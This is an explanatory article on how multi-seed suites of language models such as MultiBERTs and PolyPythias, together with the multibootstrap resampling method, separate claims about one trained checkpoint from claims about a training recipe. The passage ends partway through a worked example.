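# Multi-seed model suites and the multibootstrap: testing claims about training procedures

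## One trained model and the procedure that produced it

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, each meant to reduce the network's error on a batch of examples. For a language model, the first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the network predicts missing or upcoming words across a huge body of text. Developers often follow it with fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on one task. A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one point in training, and the final checkpoint is the model that other people download and study.

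A network's initial weights are random, and its training examples usually arrive in a random order. A computer derives these choices from a number, the training seed, so a different seed gives a different network. The training procedure, or recipe, is everything that developers fix before the run begins: the architecture, the data, the loss (the error measure that training reduces), the optimizer (the rule for correcting the weights), the remaining settings and the rule for drawing initial weights. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) counts the seeds as part of the recipe, but anyone measuring how much runs of one recipe differ has to exclude them.

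A statement about a trained network can concern either the artifact, meaning one particular set of weights, or the procedure that created it. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for BERT, a Google language model that thousands of research papers have examined, mostly through a handful of released checkpoints. Suppose a researcher finds that the public BERT checkpoint links nurses with women. The finding may be entirely correct for that checkpoint, and it matters to anyone who uses those weights, but extending it to BERT's architecture or training text means generalizing from a single run.

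Researchers have long settled for one training run because runs are expensive. König and colleagues point out that developers of the largest models can train them only once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its configurations, since one group of experiments on models with 3 billion weights used about 1.07 trillion tokens (word fragments). It adds two more seeds only for the configuration its conclusions depend on most. Multi-seed suites such as MultiBERTs and PolyPythias ease the problem by providing many runs of one recipe. The multibootstrap is a resampling method for estimating how much a result from such a suite would vary.

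The same gap exists for mechanistic findings, which are claims about how a network computes something. Most current language models are transformers, whose attention heads carry information from some positions in a text to others. A circuit is a small set of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a task. Researchers test whether a component matters through ablation. They disable it, for instance by replacing its output with zero or an average value, and measure how the network's behavior changes. Most circuit analysis studies a single model, and often a single checkpoint, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a much-studied early language model from OpenAI, they typically don't know whether another seed would have produced it.

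### What is random about a finished network?

Two statistical tools recur in this field. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many samples from the data with replacement and recomputing the result on each.

Both tools require a result that could have come out differently. A finished network's weights are fixed, so the same input always yields the same output values. (Text generation often adds random draws, but an evaluator can switch them off.) Li and Ni (2026) observe in *Measured or Real?* that rerunning a prompt in a standard benchmark with deterministic scoring gives identical answers. A p-value about a finished network therefore needs a stated source of randomness, and the choice of source determines what the p-value is about.

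| What varies | What stays fixed | Claim that the variation can support |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | The checkpoint | This checkpoint behaves this way on inputs of this kind |
| Fine-tuning seed | The pretrained checkpoint and the fine-tuning recipe | Fine-tuning this checkpoint tends to give this result |
| Training seed | The recipe | The recipe tends to produce networks with this property |
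| Analysis seed | The checkpoint and the method of study | The measurement of this checkpoint is repeatable |

Most statistical analyses in interpretability research treat the test inputs as the source of randomness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) explicitly define a component's importance as the average effect of intervening on it, over a distribution of inputs, in one fixed network. They then resample the inputs 100 times and rerun the search for a circuit each time, always in the same trained GPT-2 Small. The resulting circuits differ considerably, which is a reason for caution about the method even though the model was never retrained.

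Repeating fine-tuning with different seeds extends a claim from one fine-tuned model to the fine-tuning procedure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets the order of the data and the initial values of a small add-on matrix used in fine-tuning, while the text, settings and benchmark stay constant. The spread between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that evaluations usually report. Any comparison of two fine-tuning recipes that used only that sampling error would have understated its uncertainty by a factor of about two.

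Only the training seed bears on claims about the pretraining recipe, and its effect can be large. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight-seed experiments with models of 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, including when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Some measures varied less, including HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings.

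The analysis seed is the easiest to mistake for a training seed, because papers tend to use "seed" for both. It fixes random choices made while studying a network that already exists. In Mahale (2026), *Explanation Multiplicity*, it determines which prompts enter the sample. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), a section on stability across random seeds describes 40 repetitions of an analysis that randomly deletes data. The mean overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits was 0.973 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the procedure for finding circuits is repeatable, but no evidence that retraining the network would yield the same circuit.

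Analysis seeds still deserve checking, because a single seed may give a typical result or a badly misleading one, and the only way to find out is to draw more. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses a common control, ablating randomly chosen attention heads to see whether removing any heads would have as much effect as removing the suspected ones. In Pythia 1B, an openly released language model, the measured score was 4.05% with no ablation and 36.05% after random ablation with the one seed first reported. Eight other seeds averaged 8.02%. In OLMo 1B, a similar open model, the original seed was typical.

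Some variation has no random source. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small under thousands of combinations of analytic settings and declined to compute a p-value across them, because a researcher had designed the grid of settings rather than drawing it at random from a population.

### A million prompts, one run

A large test set narrows the error bar on one checkpoint's accuracy, but that error bar doesn't include variation between training runs. Suppose a model answers a million independent prompts with roughly even odds of success on each. The standard error of its accuracy is about 0.05 percentage points. If accuracy varies by two points from one training seed to the next, another run of the same recipe may easily land 40 standard errors away.

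Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, illustrates it with a simulated computer network, where a million data packets from one simulation run are "one experimental unit, observed a million times". He recommends counting units at the level where the experiment redraws its random conditions. For claims about a training procedure, that level is the training run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) adopts this rule and applies it to checkpoints too, so ten checkpoints saved during one run are ten measurements of one unit, however different they look.

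Testing on more inputs solves part of the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large on a task of recognizing paraphrases. BERT-Base's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. Much of this arose because different runs failed on different test sentences, and such differences cancel over a larger set. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set from the same distribution was only 0.21 points. For BERT-Large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08. An unlimited test set would therefore have removed more than nine tenths of the variance for BERT-Base, but only about a seventh for BERT-Large. The remaining variance comes from differences between the runs themselves, and only more runs can average it out.

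### The table of seeds by inputs

A table keeps the two kinds of variation apart. Each row is a training seed, each column is a test input, and each cell holds the measurement for that seed and input. Statisticians call this a crossed design because every seed is paired with every input. In the invented example below, 1 means a correct answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean of the run |
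|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Seed B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Seed C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the input | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Each cell can differ from the overall mean for three reasons. The run may be generally high or low (the seed effect), the input may be generally easy or hard (the input effect), and the run may do unusually well or badly on that input (the interaction). A study of one checkpoint has only one row. Adding columns averages out the input effects and interactions, but not the seed effect, which is the same in every cell of the row. Li and Ni make the same point about prompt wordings. If one wording makes every question easier, asking more questions does not remove the shift.

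The twelve cells are a sample, and the quantity of interest lies beyond them. Sellam and colleagues define it in two steps. Let $f_s$ be the network that seed $s$ produces, and let $\ell(x, y, f_s)$ be its score on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$. Averaging over the whole distribution of inputs gives the run's expected performance $L(s)$, and averaging that over all the seeds the recipe could use gives $\theta$:

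$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(X, Y, f_s)\big], \qquad \theta = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[L(S)\big].$$

With $n_s$ seeds and $n_x$ inputs, the estimate of $\theta$ is the plain mean of the table,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_s n_x}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} \ell(X_i, Y_i, f_{S_j}),$$

which is 0.58 in the example. The error $\hat\theta - \theta$ has two origins, since another set of seeds or another set of inputs would each have given a different mean. The multibootstrap estimates how large that error is likely to be.

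Statisticians call $\theta$ an estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, and choosing it is a substantive decision. Biderman and colleagues observe that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats seed-specific detail as noise. This is often reasonable, but less so when half the runs solve a task one way and half another, because the average may then not describe any actual run.

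The cells also have to measure the same thing in every row. Accuracy meets this requirement, but "the activity of unit 212" does not, because separate runs can store the same information in different places. Li and Ni measured how well individual dimensions of an image classifier's internal representation agreed across seeds, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability. Reliability was 0.003 before they rotated the representations into a common alignment and 0.813 afterwards. A mechanistic finding can therefore go into the table only after someone has defined what would count as the same finding in another run.

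### Origins of the distinction

The distinction is older than pretrained language models. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separated the classifier, a function that assigns inputs to classes, from the learning algorithm that builds it from examples. For example, a company selling an instrument that sorts blood cells wants the best classifier, because it will ship that one, while a company selling an email program that adapts its junk filter to each user needs the best algorithm. He listed four sources of variation that a test should handle: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm (such as random initial weights) and mislabeled examples. He concluded that one must run the algorithm several times to account for the second and third. He also described the earlier DELVE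 project, whose analysis had separate terms for the algorithm, the training set and each test example. That analysis is similar to the table above, but with training sets in place of seeds.

Two decades later, language researchers were still judging methods by comparing single trained models. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, tested this practice by comparing a method with itself. For each of seven text-labeling tasks, they trained 100,000 networks that differed only in their seeds, split them into two groups, and compared networks across the groups with a standard significance test. At a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of comparisons between identical methods should be significant. Depending on the task, 11% to 34% were. Picking the best of 50 runs on separate development data before each comparison lowered the range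 only to between 9% and 29%. They stressed that the significance test itself was sound. It correctly tested whether one trained model beat another, but researchers were using the result to judge the methods.

The next studies found that runs with similar scores on the ordinary test could still differ on other questions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT checkpoint 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifying layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models apparently reached their answers in different ways. *Understanding the Inner Workings of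 Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the relatively successful ones as using syntactic features and the others as relying on something like an unordered bag of words. Because every run started from the same pretrained checkpoint, the experiment could not show the effect of changing the pretraining seed.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated versions of them.

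In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times per task. When the models matched pronouns to people, the correlation between their gender associations and real employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to cluster together. Pretraining alone could therefore make a model more or less prone to the stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a single stress-test result applies to one checkpoint, and that claims about architectures or learning algorithms require several seeds. Their five pretraining runs revealed the variation but gave only a rough idea of its size. The following year, Sellam and colleagues, including D'Amour, released models from 25 pretraining runs.

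## The released suites and how much their runs differ in behavior

In 2021, the same year as MultiBERTs, Stanford University's Mistral project released a similar set of GPT-2 runs. Two larger suites followed in 2025. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, and *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). At Meta, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten much larger models for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* but kept the weights private. In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of weights.

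| Suite | Models | Runs | What differs between runs | Checkpoints | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | BERT-Base | 25 | Initial weights and order of examples | 25 final, plus 28 more for each of five runs | Yes |
| Mistral (2021) | GPT-2, 124M and 355M | 10 in total | Training seed | 600 per run | Yes |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Pythia, 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 10 per size | Initial weights, and order and packing of documents | 154 per run | Yes |
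| Split-seed Pythia variants | Pythia, 160M | 3 + 3 | Only the data order (3 runs) or only the initial weights (3 runs) | 154 per run | Yes |
| DataDecide (2025) | 14 sizes from 4M to 1B, each on 25 text collections | 3 per size and collection | Initial weights and data order | Over 30,000 in total | Yes |
| Llama-2-style runs (2024) | 7B | 10 | Initial weights only | 21 per run | No |

### What a new seed changes in each suite

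Sellam and colleagues trained each MultiBERTs model for two million steps. Each step updated the weights once, using a batch of 256 text sequences from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They also released intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs, saved every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that.

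The MultiBERTs recipe is close to the original BERT recipe, with several differences. Google's original text collection was unavailable, so Sellam and colleagues used a newer one gathered by the same method. They also doubled the number of training steps and used long sequences from the start. The original BERT checkpoint beats all 25 MultiBERTs at recognizing duplicate questions and loses to all 25 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. A finding that holds across the suite is therefore evidence about the MultiBERTs recipe, but it may not extend to the original checkpoint, which most papers studied.

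BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next word from the words before it, as current chatbots do. Mistral (unrelated to the French company) provides ten GPT-2 runs with 600 checkpoints each. It records training in much finer detail than MultiBERTs but has fewer runs.

PolyPythias builds on Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI designed for research on how models change during training. Pythia originally had one run per size, and van der Wal and colleagues added nine more at each of the five smallest sizes, for 45 new runs in all. Every run processes about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in 143,000 steps. Each run has 154 checkpoints, consisting of the untrained network, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every thousandth step after that.

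A new PolyPythias seed changes the training examples as well as their order. The Pythia software shuffles the documents, joins them end to end, and cuts the result into blocks of 2,049 tokens, each of which is one training example. Each seed's shuffle therefore puts different documents next to each other and, because documents vary in length, breaks them at different points. This is why van der Wal and colleagues write of "batch composition" and avoid the term "data order". It also limits some comparisons between seeds. For example, a researcher can't take a block from seed 3 and test how it affected the seed 4 model, because that model was trained on the same documents but almost certainly not on that block.

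The main suite changes the initial weights and the data order together, so it can't show which matters more. EleutherAI trained six extra models at 160M to help separate them. According to the model card for *pythia-160m-seed1*, three change only the data order and three change only the initial weights. With the original model, there are four runs for each source of variation, enough for a rough comparison. But all the data-order variants start from the same initial weights, so they don't show whether the effect of data order would be larger or smaller with different ones.

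The original Pythia model serves as seed 0 at each size, but at the two smallest sizes, 14M and 31M, it has been mixed up with a version trained on a deduplicated Pile (one with repeated documents removed). According to the corrected card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*, the 14M model's web address held the deduplicated version until February 27, 2026. The suite's collection page, EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, lists deduplicated models as seed 0 at both sizes. An unsigned independent note, Pythia Paths, traces the archived seed-0 evaluations behind the published study to these deduplicated models. If the note is right, comparisons with seed 0 at 14M and 31M reflect a change in training data as well as a change in seed. The three larger sizes are not affected.

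Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to test whether small experiments can predict which text collection will produce the best larger model. To tell differences between collections from noise, they trained three seeds for each of 25 collections and 14 sizes, or 1,050 models. All three seeds trained to the end only at 1B. At the smaller sizes, the second and third runs stopped after 25% of the planned computation. Three runs give a poor estimate of the spread for any one collection, but a researcher can pool the estimates across the 25 collections if the spread is similar in each.

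Delphi, another open family, contains models that differ only in their seed. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, used it alongside Pythia and DataDecide to measure how much such models disagree. They also tried producing many models with less compute by training one network part of the way and then continuing several copies with different data orders. The later the copies branched off, the less they disagreed at the end. Branched copies therefore tend to understate the variation between independent runs.

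### Similar scores, different answers

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each MultiBERTs model five times on each of several standard language tasks and measured how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer. On most tasks, agreement was one or two percentage points lower between models from different pretraining runs than between models that differed only in fine-tuning. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, agreement fell from 93.6% to 90.1%.

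The gap was wider on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. In its anti-stereotypical pairs, like the earlier one about the doctor and the lawyer, that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Models from the same pretraining run agreed on 88.3% of these pairs, compared with 81.9% for models from different runs, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. McCoy and colleagues had already found large differences from fine-tuning alone. The MultiBERTs result shows that pretraining is a second source of variation, though fine-tuning clearly still matters, since models from the same pretraining run disagreed on about 12% of these pairs. Gender-bias scores also varied between pretraining seeds.

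The PolyPythias runs show a similar contrast between overall scores and single answers. On eight multiple-choice tests, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds of the same size, apart from two runs at 410M. To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's κ, which adjusts the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

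A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On a four-option test where chance agreement is 25%, two runs with this κ would give different answers to 37.5% of the questions, even if their accuracy were nearly equal.

Some of this disagreement is probably guessing, since these are small models and two models that don't know an answer may easily guess differently. The published figures also compare each seed with seed 0, so the data mix-up may have lowered agreement at 14M and 31M. Neither point applies to the broader pattern over time, in which agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 while accuracy was rising. Van der Wal and colleagues think the early peak may be an artifact, because all the runs begin by favoring the same wrong answers.

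Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined this process more closely by comparing the full probabilities that models assign to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

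They averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, using five PolyPythias seeds at each size (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the error in seed 0 does not affect the results). For about the first 16 steps, every network gives nearly equal probability to every token, and the runs look alike. Between steps 16 and 256 they become even more alike, as all of them learn how common each word is. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they move sharply apart as they begin to use context, evidently in different ways at first. After that they slowly become more similar again. The larger models do this faster, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they started.

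Each run's prediction error falls almost continuously throughout training, so runs can improve and grow apart at the same time. The available MultiBERTs checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases, but they do show the later divergence and slow reconvergence. The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, rises during the early steps. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that this may have affected what they observed in those steps.

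At the end of training, runs agree best on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagree more than they did at the start of training. Common words make up most of ordinary text, so an average over it can understate how much the runs differ on the rarer words that carry much of the content.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict information such as parts of speech from a network's internal activity. The amount of information the probes could recover changed in much the same way during training in every seed. Because each network had its own probe, this shows that the information was present in every run, though it could have been stored in different places. Scores on gender-bias benchmarks, however, varied widely between seeds. The researchers attributed this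 mainly to small, unreliable benchmarks and doubted that the runs differed so much in actual bias.

The spread between runs also varies among larger models. At 1B, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations between runs of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some text collections. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* reported a smaller spread at 3B, where three baseline runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a group of tasks. The same three runs spanned 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar, so a stable average over many tasks is a poor guide to how stable the scores on individual tasks are.

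### Two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for unusual runs using four tests on which the models beat chance. For each test and size, they calculated how many standard deviations each run's accuracy was from the average across seeds, and flagged runs more than two away. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error.

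They then asked whether they could detect such failures from the weights alone. For every checkpoint, they calculated 14 summary statistics, including the average size of the weights, their variance and the spread of the singular values (numbers that describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions). They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. In this kind of model, a series of measurements comes from a system that moves between a few unobserved states. They allowed five states, numbered 0 to 4, and matched each checkpoint to the state that fits it best. The resulting sequence of states is the run's training map.

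For a stable run, the map is a straight line through the five states in order. The maps of the two outliers have forks. Both runs entered state 2 early, jumped to state 4 instead of moving to state 3 as normal, and later returned to an earlier state. These departures began long before the test scores dropped.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that these states predict a run's final accuracy, but too late to avoid much of the training in a bad run. They counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts in a linear regression to predict its final accuracy. At 410M, the regression accounted for 99% of the variance between seeds using whole runs. When they used only the first part of each run, the predictions became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of training.

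The 99% figure comes from ten runs, two of which are far from the others, so almost any measurement that separates those two would explain most of the variance. At 160M, where no run failed, the same method explained only 3%. At the other three sizes it explained 41% to 75%, but a regression with five counts and ten runs can reach moderate values by chance. The maps are good at recognizing a failed run once most of the training is complete, but there is little evidence that they can rank healthy runs.

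The states also transfer between sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted the hidden Markov model to runs at 31M, 70M or 160M parameters, then used it to label the 410M checkpoints. It explained at least 96% of the variance at 410M, compared with 18% when fitted to runs at 14M. So states learned from smaller runs that did not fail can describe the weight changes that mark a failing 410M run.

The failure rate of the 410M recipe is much less certain. Two of ten runs failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. Researchers have to include the failed runs in an average if their claim is about what the recipe produces, but can leave them out if it is about what successful training produces, as long as they set the rule for success beforehand and state it.

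### Lucky seeds on a fresh test set

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) used repeated BERT fine-tunings to separate test-set noise from real differences between runs. Its main experiments did the same for image classifiers on a far larger scale. Jordan trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, 60,000 times for each of several training durations. At the longest duration, 64 passes through the training data, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

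Picking the best of many seeds would have improved the reported score but done almost nothing for performance on new images. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves to check whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. After the long training, the run with the highest score on one half scored no better than average on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

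The explanation is that errors on different images were nearly independent across runs. One test image, for example, was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. When errors are independent, the variance of the test-set error between runs is

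$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of images. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess is what remains for real differences between runs. With a minor correction for the size of the test set, it gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. The corresponding variance is about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set.

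Jordan also proved that some variation on a finite test set is unavoidable if the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that among the images which 30% of runs label as cats, about 30% are cats. For a task with two classes, the variance in accuracy between runs is then roughly the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n is the number of test images, provided the runs' true accuracies differ little. A 5% error rate on 10,000 images would give a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. This formula closely matched the observed spread in 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10.

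Jordan documents several exceptions to this result. After only four passes through the data, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points out of an observed 0.56, so under-trained networks did differ in quality. Doubling the learning rate from its best value multiplied the real variance by about five. The unstable BERT-Large fine-tuning runs are another exception.

Runs also differed more on shifted test data. Jordan trained 1,000 larger networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Among 50 such runs, there will typically be two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point.

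Jordan also repeated an earlier study in which changing a single bit of the initial weights produced the full amount of disagreement between runs, although the result depended on how long training lasted. If language models are equally sensitive, the separate effects of initial weights and data order will not add up to their combined effect, because either change alone may be enough to alter the course of training. The split-seed Pythia variants are well suited to testing this.

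### How both pictures can be right

The advantage of Jordan's lucky seeds was mostly not real, while the pretraining seeds of MultiBERTs seem to make a real difference on HANS. The distinction between seed effects and interactions helps to reconcile these findings. Interactions alone can make two runs disagree on individual answers, without either run being better overall. For example, two runs can each answer 6,000 of 10,000 questions correctly even if only one of them is right on 3,000 questions, as long as each is right on 1,500 of those. Accuracy can therefore be stable across runs even when κ is 0.5.

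Interactions between seed and question tend to cancel on a broad test, because a run's unusual successes and failures are spread over many unrelated questions. They cancel less on the anti-stereotypical HANS examples, which all pair sentences that share words but where the first does not entail the second. A run that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will fail many of these examples together, so a tendency that hardly affects its overall MNLI score can dominate its HANS score. The same tendency is therefore an interaction in a broad population of questions but a seed effect in a narrow one.

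This is a plausible account of HANS, though Jordan does not explain why shifted data increases variance in general. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a related pattern in the DataDecide language models, where models with different seeds disagreed more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs than on ordinary web text.

The seed does affect language models' scores on ordinary tests, though, which can be checked with the ten 7B runs of Madaan and colleagues. When errors are independent, the standard deviation between runs on a fixed test cannot exceed the usual sampling error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the average accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. It reaches that limit only if every question is equally hard. A larger spread means that a run's errors on different questions are positively correlated. The table below compares the standard deviation between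 runs with the sampling error, both in percentage points. The sampling error is the half-width of the 95% interval that Madaan and colleagues report, divided by 1.96.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.71 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
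| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.80 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.10 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 1.52 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, completing the text | 14,042 | 37.47 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Madaan and colleagues stress that seed variation is generally well below the 95% confidence interval. This is true, but the half-width of that interval is about twice the sampling error, so the comparison understates how much the seeds matter. On HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and COPA, the spread between seeds is small enough to fit Jordan's account. On BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and the letter version of MMLU, it is about one and a half times the sampling error, which independent errors cannot explain. With only ten runs, each standard deviation could easily be off by 25%, but probably not by enough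 to remove the excess on all three benchmarks.

The two versions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, use the same questions, but in one the model chooses among the letters A to D and in the other it scores the text of each answer. The spread between seeds is more than twice as large for the letter version, on which the models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because a run near chance favors one letter throughout, which would link its successes and failures across questions. The size of a seed effect therefore depends partly on how a researcher measures the behavior. Madaan and colleagues also found that scoring the probabilities behind the answers, instead of counting right and wrong ones, gave a much better signal-to-noise ratio on every benchmark where they could compare the two.

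### The distance to frontier models

The largest model in these suites with ten public runs is from PolyPythias and has 410 million weights. The largest with three completed public runs has about one billion. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested public models with up to 236 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as the largest PolyPythias model. Leading developers often keep the sizes of their newest models secret.

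The public suites also differ from frontier models in how they were trained. They consist of base models, which have only been pretrained. Developers train frontier models further, in long stages, to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Each stage involves its own random choices, and none of the suites described here repeats the whole sequence.

Small models also can't show how seeds affect abilities that the models lack. On four of the eight tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, including ARC Challenge and WinoGrande, every PolyPythias model scored at about chance. Similar scores near chance across seeds don't show how much runs would differ once a larger model could do the task.

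Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide the best available basis for extrapolating to larger models. They measured disagreement as the improvement in prediction from combining several models, and found that it shrinks roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $\gamma$ was between 0.15 and 0.20 for the DataDecide and Delphi families. A tenfold increase in size therefore removes only about 30% to 37% of the disagreement. If the trend continued from one billion weights to one trillion, far beyond the sizes in these families, 25% to 35% would remain.

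That estimate concerns average predictions on ordinary text, not how often a large training run goes wrong. The smaller PolyPythias models are little help in predicting such failures, because none of their 40 runs had a loss spike, while two of the ten runs at 410M did.

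## The multibootstrap, step by step

The multibootstrap starts from a finished table with a value for each seed on each input, and needs no further training. It still estimates $\theta$, the average of the expected scores $L(s)$ over every seed the recipe could use, and does so with the table's mean, $\hat\theta$. Each cell holds the per-input metric $\ell$, which can record whether an answer is right or measure something inside the network, such as how far a score falls when an attention head is ablated.

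If a laboratory could repeat a whole study thousands of times, with new training runs and new inputs each time, it would see directly how $\hat\theta$ scatters around $\theta$. The multibootstrap imitates those repetitions by drawing from the seeds and inputs already in the table:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    draw n_s seeds from the n_s rows, with replacement
    draw n_x inputs from the n_x columns, with replacement
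    keep every cell where a drawn row meets a drawn column
    record the mean of those cells
sort the 1,000 recorded means
report the 25th and the 975th as a 95% interval
```

Drawing with replacement means that a seed can appear twice in one repeat and be missing from the next. Without replacement, every repeat would return the original table. If stars mark the drawn seeds and inputs, the mean recorded in one repeat is

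$$\hat\theta^* = \frac{1}{n_s n_x}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} \ell(X_i^*, Y_i^*, f_{S_j^*}).$$

The method assumes that the unknown error $\hat\theta - \theta$ should behave like $\hat\theta^* - \hat\theta$, so it substitutes the latter, which a computer can generate as often as needed.

### One resample by hand

Suppose researchers have three runs of the same training recipe. In each run, they use a fixed rule to pick an attention head, disable it, and record how many points the model's score drops on each of four prompts. The numbers are invented.

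| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Seed B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Seed C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
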